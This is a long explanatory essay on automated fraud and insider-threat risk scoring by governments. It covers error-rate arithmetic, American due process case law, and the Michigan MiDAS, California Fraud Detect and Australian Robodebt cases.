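# Automated risk-scoring of individuals in government fraud and insider-threat programmes: due process, human review and public disclosure

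## How risk scores work, how often they are wrong, and what due process requires

Automated risk-scoring uses software to decide which people in a large group a government agency should examine. Benefit offices and tax authorities use it to look for fraud. Defence and intelligence agencies use it in insider-threat programmes, which look for employees or contractors who may misuse their access. The software may produce a risk score, a number or category that ranks a person by estimated likelihood of fraud, error or threat. Or it may simply flag the person for attention.

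A flag is a reason to review someone's file. Problems arise when an agency treats it as a finding and stops a payment, demands money back or suspends an employee before anyone has done that review. Under American case law, the procedures the state must follow before acting on a flag depend partly on how often flags are wrong.

### Where flags come from

The simplest source is a fixed rule, such as flagging any bank account that receives benefits for more than five people. A data match compares records about one person in two databases and flags any disagreement. An unemployment office, for example, might compare the earnings a claimant declared with the wages an employer reported. *Fraud Risk Management* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, describes a data-matching service at the US Treasury called Do Not Pay. Agencies use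 it to check the people and companies they are about to pay against other records, including lists of firms barred from government business.

Analysts train a risk-scoring model on past cases with known outcomes, so that features common among past offenders raise the score. They then apply the model to people whose outcomes are not yet known. The past cases are the weak point, because investigators found fraud only where they looked for it. If they looked mostly at one neighbourhood or one type of family, the model will give high scores to more similar people. Fairness audits try to measure this bias.

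A detector of unusual behaviour doesn't need examples of past offenders. It measures how far someone departs from a norm, which may be the person's own habits or those of colleagues. An analyst who suddenly downloads ten times the usual number of files gets a high score, even if the reason is a new assignment. The detector can also miss a careful thief whose behaviour looks ordinary. GAO recounts press reports of an alleged ring that overbilled Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, by more than $2 billion, using many small charges spread over many victims.

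Real systems often mix these methods, but the difference affects how a person can contest the result. Someone flagged by a data match can show that one of the two records is wrong, but someone given a high score by a trained model may have no single fact to rebut, because the score reflects a resemblance to other people. Gilman (2026) makes roughly this distinction among the best-known failures in *Code and Consequences*, a law review article on fraud detection in welfare programmes. Michigan's unemployment system and Australia's Robodebt scheme compared records for discrepancies, while the Dutch childcare benefits system included machine learning intended to predict what type of person would commit fraud.

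### From a flag to an adverse action

A score has no effect until someone sets a threshold, the value above which a person is flagged. Rules and data matches also have thresholds, set by how large a discrepancy an office is willing to ignore. Agencies can base the threshold on how many false accusations they will tolerate or on how many files their staff can review in a month, and the two methods can produce very different thresholds.

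When a claimant's declared earnings fall $900 short of the employer's figure, the office can write and ask why, which takes the claimant an afternoon and causes some worry. It can hold the next payment until the claimant answers, or end the benefit. It can declare a debt, add a penalty, and take both out of later payments. It can send the file to a prosecutor, who will need to prove a crime in court. For a flagged government employee or contractor, the equivalent steps are suspended access, loss of a security clearance and dismissal. All of these steps except the letter are adverse actions, meaning they harm the person, and a single $900 discrepancy could in principle lead to any of the financial ones. Adverse actions differ in how much evidence an official adds between the flag and the harm.

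The missing evidence usually concerns intent. GAO defines fraud as obtaining something of value through wilful misrepresentation, which covers false statements made knowingly, in deliberate ignorance or with reckless disregard for the truth. An overpayment is any money beyond what the person was entitled to, and may result from a misread form or the agency's own mistake. A data match can reveal an overpayment but not the person's state of mind. Gilman argues that before the pandemic most of what American welfare agencies called fraud was either honest error under complicated rules or theft by others in the system, such as caseworkers. An agency that moves straight from a discrepancy to a fraud penalty has therefore not established the wilful misrepresentation that fraud requires.

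### How often the flags are wrong

Four quantities describe the errors. The base rate is the share of all the people scored who really are what the system looks for. The detection rate is the share of those real cases that the system flags. The false positive rate is the share of innocent people that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged people who are real cases, and it is the number that matters most to anyone deciding what to do about a flag. Writing *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false positive rate:

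$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}$$

Suppose an agency scores 100,000 claimants, of whom 2% commit fraud, and the system flags 80% of the fraudsters and 5% of everyone else. It flags 1,600 of the 2,000 fraudsters and 4,900 of the 98,000 innocent claimants. About three-quarters of the 6,500 people flagged are therefore innocent, which means the system's precision is about 25%.

Innocent claimants outnumber fraudsters by 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging even one in twenty of them produces more false flags than correct ones. This surprises people because the system's accuracy figures sound good. The agency could truthfully announce that its system wrongly flags only one innocent claimant in twenty, or that it classifies 94.7% of people correctly, but a system that flagged nobody would classify 98% correctly.

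A stricter threshold improves precision but lets more fraud through. Suppose it cuts the detection rate to 50% and the false positive rate to 1%.

| Setting | Real cases flagged | Innocent people flagged | Real cases missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold, 2% base rate | 1,600 | 4,900 | 400 | 25% |
| Stricter threshold, 2% base rate | 1,000 | 980 | 1,000 | 51% |
| Original threshold, 10% base rate | 8,000 | 4,500 | 2,000 | 64% |

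The stricter setting flags 3,920 fewer innocent people but misses 600 more fraudsters, or about six and a half fewer false flags for each additional fraudster missed. The looser threshold may be fine if flagged people only receive a polite letter, but probably not if their payments are frozen. In the bottom row of the table, the same software's precision rises from 25% to 64% because fraud is more common, so a vendor's results from one programme may not carry over to another. Precision falls just as fast when the threat is rarer, which is the central difficulty in detecting threats as rare as espionage.

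Precision and detection rate are both hard to observe. An agency learns its precision by investigating the people it flagged, but to learn its detection rate it has to investigate people it did not flag. In the example, 400 of the 93,500 unflagged claimants are fraudsters, so a random check of 1,000 of those files would find about four. Few agencies will want to spend staff time on such a check, but without it a claimed detection rate is mostly guesswork.

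Precision also depends on what the agency counts as a hit. Suppose 1,500 of the 4,900 innocent claimants had received a small overpayment by mistake. An agency that counts any overpayment as a hit would report 3,100 hits out of 6,500, or 48%. That is nearly double the precision for fraud, although the system is the same.

### The case for scoring

This arithmetic does not show that agencies should stop scoring people, because the alternatives also make errors. Suppose the agency in the example can examine 6,500 files a year. If it picks them at random, it will investigate about 130 fraudsters and 6,370 innocent people. If it uses the scoring system, it will investigate 1,600 fraudsters and 4,900 innocent people. To find that many fraudsters at random, it would have to examine 80,000 claimants, 78,400 of them innocent. Tip-offs avoid that work, but they can come from accusers who are, as the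 US Supreme Court warned long ago, "motivated by malice, vindictiveness, intolerance, prejudice, or jealousy". A score with 25% precision, followed by a competent and courteous check, may well be the least harmful of these methods.

GAO estimated that the US federal government lost between $233 billion and $521 billion a year to fraud, or 3% to 7% of average federal obligations, using data from fiscal years 2018 to 2022. It gathered investigative records and reports from twelve agencies that account for about 90% of obligations, and sorted fraud into adjudicated, detected and undetected. It then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random combinations of plausible assumptions and records the spread of results. The published range covers the middle 90% of those results.

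Most of GAO's estimated total is inferred. Fraud confirmed by a court or similar body came to between $4.41 billion and $7.31 billion a year. That figure leaves out settlements and rests on poor records. For 2021, the Defense Department reported no confirmed fraud to the White House budget office, while its own inspector general reported at least $1.1 billion. The budget office rejected GAO's estimate but generally accepted its recommendations for better data, which GAO still listed as open in spring 2026. GAO also warned against applying its 3% to 7% range to any single programme. The estimate is a good reason to look harder for fraud, but the range is a share of dollars across all federal spending, including contracts, so it can't be used as the base rate of fraud among, say, disability claimants.

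Some programmes suffer heavy fraud. GAO put pandemic-era fraud losses in unemployment insurance at $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of what the programme paid out. Gilman, a critic of these systems, accepts that this fraud was real and attributes most of it to organised criminals, who filed claims under stolen identities, used bots to apply in several states at once and built fake agency websites to harvest personal data. A caseworker reading one application at a time would struggle to spot such a pattern, but software that compares thousands of applications can detect it easily. However, a system's success at detecting five hundred claims from one device does not show that it can judge whether a waitress misreported her tips.

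Political pressure favours more and earlier detection of fraud. In March 2026 President Trump created a task force on fraud in federal benefit programmes. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Order 14395, "Establishing the Task Force to Eliminate Fraud"* (2026) lists controls before payment and wider data sharing among the task force's priorities, and notes that programmes which let applicants vouch for their own eligibility lost billions during the pandemic. GAO also found that agencies say they lack the expertise, data and tools to manage fraud risk well. Checking before payment avoids having to recover money from criminals, which seldom works. But if a check delays payment by two months, it harms an eligible person with no savings even if the money eventually arrives.

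### What the Constitution requires

In the United States, the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments forbid the government to take a person's liberty or property without due process of law. In practice, the government must give the person notice, a chance to reply and an impartial decision, either before the taking or soon afterwards. Most disputes are about this timing, and the starting point for cases about benefits is the Supreme Court's decision in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970).

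New York City residents sued after the city cut off their welfare payments. The procedure the city defended involved several people. A caseworker who doubted a recipient's eligibility had to discuss those doubts with the recipient and get a supervisor's agreement. The recipient then received a letter with reasons and had seven days to request a review by a more senior official and submit a written statement. A full hearing was available after the payments stopped. The Court found the notice adequate but the rest of the procedure unconstitutional, because the recipient could not speak to the official who made the decision or question adverse witnesses. Justice Brennan wrote for the majority that a person who loses welfare by mistake may lose "the very means by which to live while he waits".

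The hearing therefore had to come first. It could be informal, but the recipient had to be able to appear in person, challenge the evidence and bring a lawyer at their own expense. The decision-maker could not have taken part in the decision under review, had to rely only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing, and had to give reasons. These requirements are hard to meet if nobody at the hearing can explain the risk score.

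The state objected on grounds of cost, arguing that stopping payments at once protects public funds and reduces the number of hearings, since most people accept a termination without protest. The Court conceded that the state would probably never recover what it paid to ineligible people before a hearing, but answered that it could hold its hearings faster. Justice Black, dissenting, thought it absurd that the government would have to keep paying people who had deliberately cheated it simply because no hearing had yet taken place. The same complaint appears in almost every modern argument for freezing payments as soon as someone is flagged.

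Six years later the Court retreated somewhat in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. Justice Powell (1976) wrote for a majority that refused to require a hearing before Social Security disability benefits are stopped. The opinion set out three factors that American courts still weigh: the private interest at stake; the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of it, and the probable value of further safeguards; and the government's interest, including cost.

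Eldridge lost on all three factors. Disability benefits do not depend on financial need, so Powell thought the hardship of a wrongful cut-off was likely to be smaller, even though the wait for a final decision exceeded a year. The decision depended on medical reports, which doctors can put in writing. Hearings for everyone would be expensive, and the money might eventually come "out of the pockets of the deserving". But the case should not be read as permission to act on a flag alone. Eldridge got no oral hearing before his payments stopped, but he had filled in a questionnaire, the agency had consulted his physician and a psychiatrist, and he had received its tentative conclusion with reasons and a chance to answer. The agency also gave recipients' representatives access to the whole file.

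The system's precision affects the risk of wrongful deprivation. If the agency in the example stops payments as soon as the system raises a flag, 4,900 of its 6,500 terminations are wrong, a risk of 75%. Suppose instead that officials review every flag first, clear 90% of the innocent people and mistakenly clear 5% of the fraudsters. The agency then stops 2,010 payments, 490 of them wrongly, and the risk falls to 24%. The probable value of the safeguard is 4,410 wrongful terminations avoided, but it requires 6,500 reviews and misses 80 fraudsters. If tired or credulous reviewers clear only half of the innocent people, the risk stays at about 60% even if they catch every fraudster. This could happen through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A court cannot do this calculation unless the agency has measured its errors.

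The parties will also disagree about what to measure. In Eldridge's case, critics of the agency pointed out that 58.6% of appealed reconsideration decisions were reversed. Powell replied that the reversal rate across all denials was 12.2%, or 3.3% without the reversals made at the quicker reconsideration stage. The two lower figures count everyone who did not appeal as correctly denied, which is doubtful where people are ill, poor or confused about why their money stopped. Powell considered such statistics relevant but not decisive. He also wrote that procedure should reflect the risk of error "as applied to the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". A system that is wrong about three in four of the people it flags has a problem by that standard.

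Public employees have some of the same protection. Powell cited with approval an earlier decision in which federal workers facing dismissal received notice, a copy of the charge and a chance to respond in writing and in person, with a full hearing afterwards. But the Court had also let the government summarily exclude a worker from a military site, reasoning that the government was managing its own internal affairs. Insider-threat programmes fall between those two rulings.

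### Why automation strains these rules

Danielle Citron's 2008 paper *Technological Due Process* argued that automated systems had outgrown this framework and needed their own procedures. Under American administrative law, she observed, an agency owes a person notice and a hearing when it decides their case, and owes the public an explanation and a chance to take part when it makes a general rule. Software does both at once without either set of safeguards. Programmers who turn a benefits manual into code have to decide what its vague phrases mean, and sometimes they get it wrong, as Citron says happened in Colorado's benefits system. Their mistake then becomes a new rule that applies to thousands of people and that no legislator, judge or citizen has read.

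Citron argues that hearings don't fix this. People receive notices too poor to act on, some systems keep no record of which facts and rules produced a decision, and hearing officers tend to assume that the computer is right. The Mathews factors make things worse because courts applying them weigh costs one case at a time. Suppose an expert would charge $50,000 to find out why a system miscalculates, and the mistake costs each claimant $600. In any single hearing, the fee far exceeds the amount at stake. But if the mistake affects 4,900 people, their combined loss is $2.94 million, far more than the fee. Citron proposed moving part of the burden from the claimant to the state through what she called an inquisitorial model of quality control, in which officials test the system themselves instead of waiting for a claimant to expose its faults.

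She acknowledged that automation saves money and applies a rule the same way every time, which can't be guaranteed of caseworkers. That consistency also means that a single coding error affects everyone subject to the faulty rule. Eighteen years later, drawing on Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands, Gilman similarly concludes that hearings are vital to the individual but inadequate against an error on that scale, and that relief often arrives years after the harm.

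Citron's two tracks also help to separate two demands that campaigners often treat as one under the word "transparency". Individual notice means telling a person that a system has flagged them, on what grounds and how to reply. Public disclosure means publishing that the system exists, how it works and how well it performs. A claimant with good notice can show that the $900 belonged to someone else with a similar name, but cannot learn from one letter that three-quarters of such letters go to innocent people. A researcher can learn that from published error rates, but cannot use them to restore anyone's payment.

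Agencies often object that publication would teach fraudsters how to stay below the threshold. This objection has some merit for exact rules and cut-off values, but much less for precision, the false positive rate and the number of decisions reversed, because knowing how often a fraud detector is wrong does not help anyone evade it.

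## Unemployment benefits in Michigan and California

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). For almost two years the agency let it take many cases from the first flag to a fraud penalty without any official looking at them. According to Gilman, the agency laid off a third of its staff when it adopted MiDAS, including nearly all of its fraud investigators. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called the system "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". MiDAS matched records and applied fixed rules, and it contained no trained model.

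At the end of 2020, California's unemployment office used a commercial scoring tool to flag claims. It stopped paying more than a million flagged claims while it checked them, a milder response than Michigan's because it accused nobody of fraud. Over half of the claims turned out to be legitimate.

### From a mismatch to a seized tax refund

Some Michigan cases began when a former employer objected that the worker had quit and so didn't qualify. Others began with a comparison of benefit and wage records going back six years. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but the agency paid benefits by the week, so MiDAS divided the quarter's wages by 13 and assumed the worker had earned that amount every week. Judge Alice Batchelder, dissenting in part in the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (2023), gives the example of a woman who collects benefits in January, then finds a job and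 earns $1,300 in March. MiDAS would count her as earning $100 a week for the whole quarter, including the January weeks when she had no income and truthfully reported none. Khadija Cole, one of the people who later sued, received a notice that listed her earnings as $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks.

MiDAS then sent the person a questionnaire. Claimants who had opted for electronic correspondence got a generic email asking them to check their online account, and had 10 days to answer. The others got a paper form at the last address on file and had 14 days. Many people had stopped claiming years earlier and had no reason to log in, and thousands of letters came back undelivered. If no answer arrived in time, MiDAS recorded that the claimant had intentionally misled the agency. According to a US Labor Department investigation that Batchelder cites, most of the automatic fraud findings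 were made this way.

The agency then sent the claimant three notices. The first explained why the agency thought it had overpaid, and the second accused the claimant of misleading the agency or concealing information. Both had the same title and form number, and neither gave a reason for believing the claimant had lied. The third listed the debt, which was the overpayment plus a penalty of two to four times that amount, with interest at 1% a month. Stephen Geskey, a senior agency official, testified that no other state had so high a penalty and that most charged 10% to 15%. The agency charged Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff in the federal lawsuit, a penalty of $28,380 on $7,095 in benefits.

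She had 30 days to appeal. The notices did not mention that a person with a good reason could appeal late. They included a phone number for questions, but state auditors found that the agency left over 90% of calls to it unanswered. After the 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand for payment, then intercepted state and federal tax refunds. If the refunds didn't cover the debt, the agency garnished the person's wages, taking part of each pay cheque through the employer.

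### The questionnaire

People who did answer could accidentally give responses that led to a fraud finding. The form asked about "possible ineligibility or disqualification" and did not contain the word "fraud". The first question asked whether the claimant had intentionally provided false information, yes or no. The second asked why the claimant believed they were entitled to benefits and offered eight answers. Batchelder sets out what MiDAS did with each.

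| Answer to the second question | Result |
|---|---|
| Needed the money; someone else certified for me; someone else filed my claim | Fraud |
| Had not been paid yet when reporting; reported net pay instead of gross; did not understand how to report; thought the employer reported earnings | Overpayment by mistake |
| Other | Case leaves the automatic process |
| No answer by the deadline | Fraud |

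Nearly everyone who claims unemployment benefits needs the money, so an honest person could easily tick the first answer. MiDAS treated that answer as an admission of fraud, even if the person had denied any intentional falsehood one question earlier. The list had no option for people who thought they met the conditions for benefits. The form also invited a written statement and evidence, but according to Batchelder, MiDAS ignored these unless the claimant had chosen "Other".

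Some of this came from advice by CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm the agency had paid. CSG told the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination", and to offer claimants fewer answers that led to an innocent explanation. It also recommended that the form make clear it concerned fraud and show how much money was at stake. The agency's new form did neither, and it dropped an earlier warning that not replying would result in a finding of fraud.

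CSG wanted an examiner to review the decisions MiDAS proposed, and did not recommend full automation either. But under its plan examiners would need a manager's approval only when they disagreed with a proposed decision, which would give those with a backlog of files a strong incentive to agree.

### How often the findings were wrong

The best-known figure is that 93% of the cases reviewed showed no fraud. It comes from a 2016 review by the agency and the US Labor Department, although Batchelder and others have credited it to the state's Auditor General. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the system had flagged 53,633 cases, and that reviewers examined 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965. MiDAS had decided the reviewed cases by itself, and they were not a random sample of all the cases it had handled.

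The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then reviewed cases in which staff had played some part. In May 2017, its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* reported on the first half of them. Three months later, its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* gave results for every fraud case from October 2013 to August 2015 that the claimant had not appealed.

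| Review | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic findings, 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Findings with staff involvement, May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| All unappealed automatic findings, August 2017 | 40,195 | 85% |
| All unappealed findings with staff involvement, August 2017 | 22,589 | 44% |

The August figures are better because they cover all the unappealed cases. They show that about 15% of the automatic findings were real fraud, compared with 56% of the findings with staff involvement.

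A reversal did not always mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. According to the agency, in most of the reversed cases it had overpaid someone who had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS could not distinguish such errors from fraud. In the May review, 72% of the reversals involved averaged wages. The Labor Department had disallowed averaging, so the agency dropped those cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often did not. A few of those claimants may have committed fraud that the agency could not prove. In another 15% of the reversals, about 1,000 cases, the agency learned something new by contacting the claimant, which it could have done before making the accusation.

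The drop from 85% to 44% doesn't establish that human review had an effect, since the cases that reached an investigator may have differed to begin with. Human review was also sometimes a weak check. Examiners applied the same decision rules as the software, which required a finding of fraud whenever a questionnaire went unanswered, and they had no real authority to reject a flag. In some cases, it isn't clear that an examiner was involved at all. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings against Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff, but the log lists the steps under "batch", the label for automatic processing, and shows that they took place within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

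Bad data made things worse. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records, obtained by the Detroit Free Press, that pointed to a major fault in the transfer of files into the new system. MiDAS often accused people without all the necessary information.

Published totals of the people accused range from about 34,000 to 40,000, largely because they count different things. The lower figure is probably the number of automatic findings that the agency reversed, since 85% of 40,195 is about 34,000. The higher figure matches the agency's May 2017 estimate that roughly 50,000 cases involved about 40,000 people. By August, the agency had raised the number of people to 49,910. Including cases with staff involvement, the agency reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70% of those reviewed, the percentage reported in WKAR's *Michigan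 Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017).

The reversal figures are for cases, and one person could have several. The 49,910 people had 67,739 cases, including 4,955 that went through appeals, for an average of 1.36 each. If the same average held for the reversed cases, they would involve roughly 32,000 people.

### What it did to people

Cahoo learned the size of her debt from a credit report while preparing to file for bankruptcy. Mendyk had moved, and the agency sent its notices to her old address. It didn't follow up when the letters came back, and it took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages between May 2014 and July 2016. Cahoo admitted that she had deleted emails from the agency. Mendyk admitted that she had reported her wages wrongly, though she maintained that it was a mistake. Unemployment offices ordinarily deal with people who lose track of paperwork and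 misreport sums, and a fair procedure has to work for them.

Gilman collects reports of lost homes, broken marriages and suicide attempts, and of job applicants who struggled because a fraud finding appeared in their background checks. Prosecutors charged 186 people with crimes and later dropped the charges. The number of bankruptcies is uncertain. Gilman gives it as "more than a thousand" in one place and "over 11,000" in another, from different press accounts. Some of those people might have gone bankrupt anyway. Three of the four plaintiffs whose claims reached the 2023 appeal went bankrupt. The agency's policy was to send the files of bankrupt debtors to the state attorney general, whose lawyers could ask the court not to cancel the debt. Two of the plaintiffs signed judgments in 2017 admitting fraud.

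According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), a Michigan fund that received the penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and the legislature took $10 million from it to help balance the budget. The refunds after the reviews came to $20.8 million, which was small compared with the penalties because the agency had never collected much of what it demanded. In the May 2017 review, it owed a refund in only 13% of the reversed cases.

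### What the courts decided

Michigan settled an early federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, by agreeing to suspend collection on the automatic findings and review them, but claims for compensation took much longer to resolve.

In December 2014, Michigan's unemployment agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He followed the instructions in the notices and protested on time through the agency's website. In June 2015, the agency took his tax refund before resolving his protest. He sued on 9 September. Three weeks later, the agency accepted that he had been eligible all along, and it eventually returned his money.

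In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held in his case that the harm occurs when the state takes the property, so the time limit for suing runs from the seizure, not from an earlier notice. In a second ruling, *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), it held by four votes to three that people can claim damages from the state for a breach of the Michigan constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another adequate remedy exists. The majority rejected the agency's argument that its own appeals process was such a remedy, because the plaintiffs were challenging the use of MiDAS to take property without a fair procedure, not appealing a benefits decision.

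Justice Viviano dissented, arguing that only the legislature may create a right to damages. The court had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so it never ruled on whether MiDAS had denied them due process. The parties settled in 2024 for $20 million.

The *Cahoo* plaintiffs sued individual officials and the companies that had helped build MiDAS. The companies argued that agency staff, not the software, had decided most of the plaintiffs' cases. The district court considered this irrelevant because staff and software followed the same rules, and the plaintiffs were also complaining about inadequate notice. FAST Enterprises, which had configured the system, and CSG, which had managed the project, then blamed the agency for setting the rules. The court let the claims against both proceed, though it found the case against CSG closer because merely giving bad advice would not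 have been enough to make it liable. In a second opinion, *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2021), the court held that the forms did not adequately tell people they were accused of fraud, but left it to a jury to decide how the forms had affected each plaintiff. No jury heard the claims against the contractors, which settled in 2024 for $120,000 and $60,000, according to Gilman.

Two agency officials, Geskey and the former director Sharon Moffett-Massey, were not held liable. Geskey testified that he had advised against the rules for finding fraud. Moffett-Massey switched off the automatic findings in August 2015, after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. But when a Labor Department administrator told her the next month that an automated system was not allowed to make such findings, she replied that the regulations contained no such limit.

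The Michigan officials sued over MiDAS relied on qualified immunity, a doctrine that protects officials from personal liability unless they broke clearly established law. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit refused to dismiss the case because the plaintiffs alleged that MiDAS cut off current benefits without notice or a hearing. By 2023 the evidence showed that none of the four remaining plaintiffs had lost a payment they were receiving at the time. The agency had accused them over past benefits, sent notices, and taken their money months or years later, and several levels of appeal were open in the meantime. Chief Judge Sutton found MiDAS hard to defend as policy, but found that no earlier case clearly prohibited this sequence of steps. He did not decide whether the notices met constitutional standards.

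Batchelder thought the harm occurred when the agency issued the finding, and she would have let a jury decide whether the plaintiffs had received proper notice before then. Her position seems closer to what people experienced, since an appeal does little for someone who learns of the accusation after the deadline. The majority accepted that ignoring returned mail was a weak point for the agency, but nobody had shown that these two officials were responsible.

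### What Michigan changed

Since August 2015 only staff have made fraud findings, and the agency has told them to contact the claimant or employer if they need more information. Michigan later banned by law fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer has identified. That ban would have prevented the worst of the automatic cases. Its effect in the others depends on what the official does before agreeing with the computer. An official who applied the old rules to an unanswered form would still find fraud.

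According to Gilman, a $55 million settlement for people who had to repay benefits before the agency resolved their appeals was awaiting final approval in April 2025. Gilman also describes litigation accusing the agency of improperly freezing benefits in breach of the *Zynda* settlement. In its response to a state audit, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) said that for ordinary claims it had programmed MiDAS to allow a stop on payment when it received conflicting information about a material fact.

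### California's frozen claims

During the pandemic, California's Employment Development Department paid many claims filed under stolen identities. Late in 2020, it had Thomson Reuters screen its claims with Fraud Detect, a product that looks for suspicious characteristics. Around the turn of the year, the department suspended payment on about 1.1 million claims the tool had flagged.

The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises California's legislature on the budget, reported in 2022 that about 600,000 of those claims (55%) were later confirmed as legitimate, so at most 45% of the flags were correct. The true share was probably lower, because some legitimate claims will have gone unconfirmed when the claimant found work, gave up or failed to get through the identity check. On these numbers Fraud Detect did better than MiDAS, but its task was easier, because detecting an impostor means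 establishing whether the claimant is the person named on the claim and doesn't require judging intent.

The department defended the suspensions as a precaution against fraud and asked claimants to verify their identity. Legitimate claimants went weeks without benefits, and some went months, during the pandemic. In January 2024 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, complained about Fraud Detect to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Gilman, who cites coverage of that complaint, objects that vendors of such tools combine government records with personal data gathered without people's knowledge. But the department itself chose to stop payments on over a million flagged claims, when it could have used the flags to decide which claims staff checked first.

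### Whether a freeze needs the same protection as a penalty

The argument for freezing payments before a hearing is that the state usually cannot recover money paid to an identity thief, whereas a penalty can wait because the debt will still exist later. A thief also has no reason to attend a hearing, so offering one before each suspension would mostly prolong the payments. A freeze is temporary, and if the agency made a mistake, it can pay the arrears in full and the claimant is left with no record of fraud.

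A person with no wages may not be able to wait for back payments. This was the reasoning in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, and it applies to unemployment benefits better than to most payments. Suppose each of California's frozen claims was worth $300 a week. The freeze would then have withheld $180 million a week from people with legitimate claims and at most $150 million a week from everyone else. The state would eventually repay the first sum and keep the second, but families with legitimate claims had to cover rent and food in the meantime, and back payments would not restore a home lost to eviction.

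American law protects claimants against a benefit freeze more than one might expect. The Sixth Circuit's two rulings in *Cahoo* imply that officials plainly break the law if they stop a current benefit without notice or a hearing, but may not if they impose a penalty four times as large on an old claim and allow appeals before collecting it. A short hold to check someone's identity is arguably less serious than the termination of benefits in *Goldberg*. Under the Mathews factors, though, a hold harms the claimant more with every week it lasts, and an error rate of 55% makes a long hold hard to justify.

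Claimants therefore need different protection in the two cases, and they need it sooner when payments are frozen. When an agency suspects a stolen identity, it seems reasonable to stop the payment first, if the agency tells the claimant the same day what the problem is and how to fix it, and resumes payment if it misses its own short deadline. On this view, California's mistake was to freeze far more claims than it could check quickly. The case for freezing is much weaker in a Michigan-style dispute over whether someone quit or was laid off, because the agency knows who the claimant is and can recover an overpayment from later benefits.

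A penalty for fraud can wait for a hearing, and it requires evidence of intent. When a suspected impostor doesn't reply, an agency has some reason to keep the payment on hold, but Michigan's agency treated a failure to reply as proof that the claimant had lied.

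## Australia's Robodebt scheme

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. The department compared the income people had declared to Centrelink, its benefits office, with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. Where the two differed, it calculated debts by averaging the employer-reported income over time. Like Michigan's system, the scheme counted wages in weeks when people had not worked. The fullest account comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, which called the scheme "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal".

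### Income averaging

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office had only the total each employer had paid and the period it covered, which employers could report as the whole financial year. The department therefore divided the total evenly among the fortnights in that period. It applied some rules to allow for people's circumstances, but the scheme was based on even division.

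A person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lose the job and spend the other 13 on benefits with no earnings. The tax office has a record of A$26,000 for the year, while Centrelink has a declaration of zero for the time on benefits. Both records are correct, but they differ, so the data match flags the case. Averaging then assigns the person earnings of A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights. For simplicity, this example assumes that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight for someone with no income and nothing for someone who earns A$1,000 or more.

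| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | A$0 | A$0 |

The person owes nothing, but on the averaged figures they were never entitled to any payment and must repay all A$6,500. The scheme's 10% penalty would raise the demand to A$7,150.

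The result also depends on the dates the employer entered. If the employer had listed only the six months of work, averaging would have given A$2,000 for each of those fortnights and no debt. Averaging works for people with steady pay all year, but they seldom need benefits. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the Commission, points out on the site Austaxpolicy that it works especially badly for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. A student who finishes a course in November and starts a full-time job will have both benefits and wages in one tax year.

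### Who had to prove what

The department had matched its records against tax data for years before Robodebt. Each year, staff picked the roughly 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if the discrepancy remained, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. The department might raise a debt only after these steps.

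Under Robodebt, the department planned to review 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, with as little staff involvement as possible. After the full launch in September 2016, it sent 20,000 notices a week, whereas it had previously reviewed 20,000 files a year. Each notice told the recipient to go online and check the employer's figure. If the recipient did not reply, the department averaged the figure and raised a debt. If the recipient confirmed the figure, which was often correct as a yearly total, the department still averaged it and had not warned that it would. Recipients could avoid averaging only by supplying details of their actual earnings that the department accepted.

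Recipients often had to find payslips from as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Some employers had closed or were unhelpful, and some recipients did not want a former boss to know they had been on benefits. The department left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people online.

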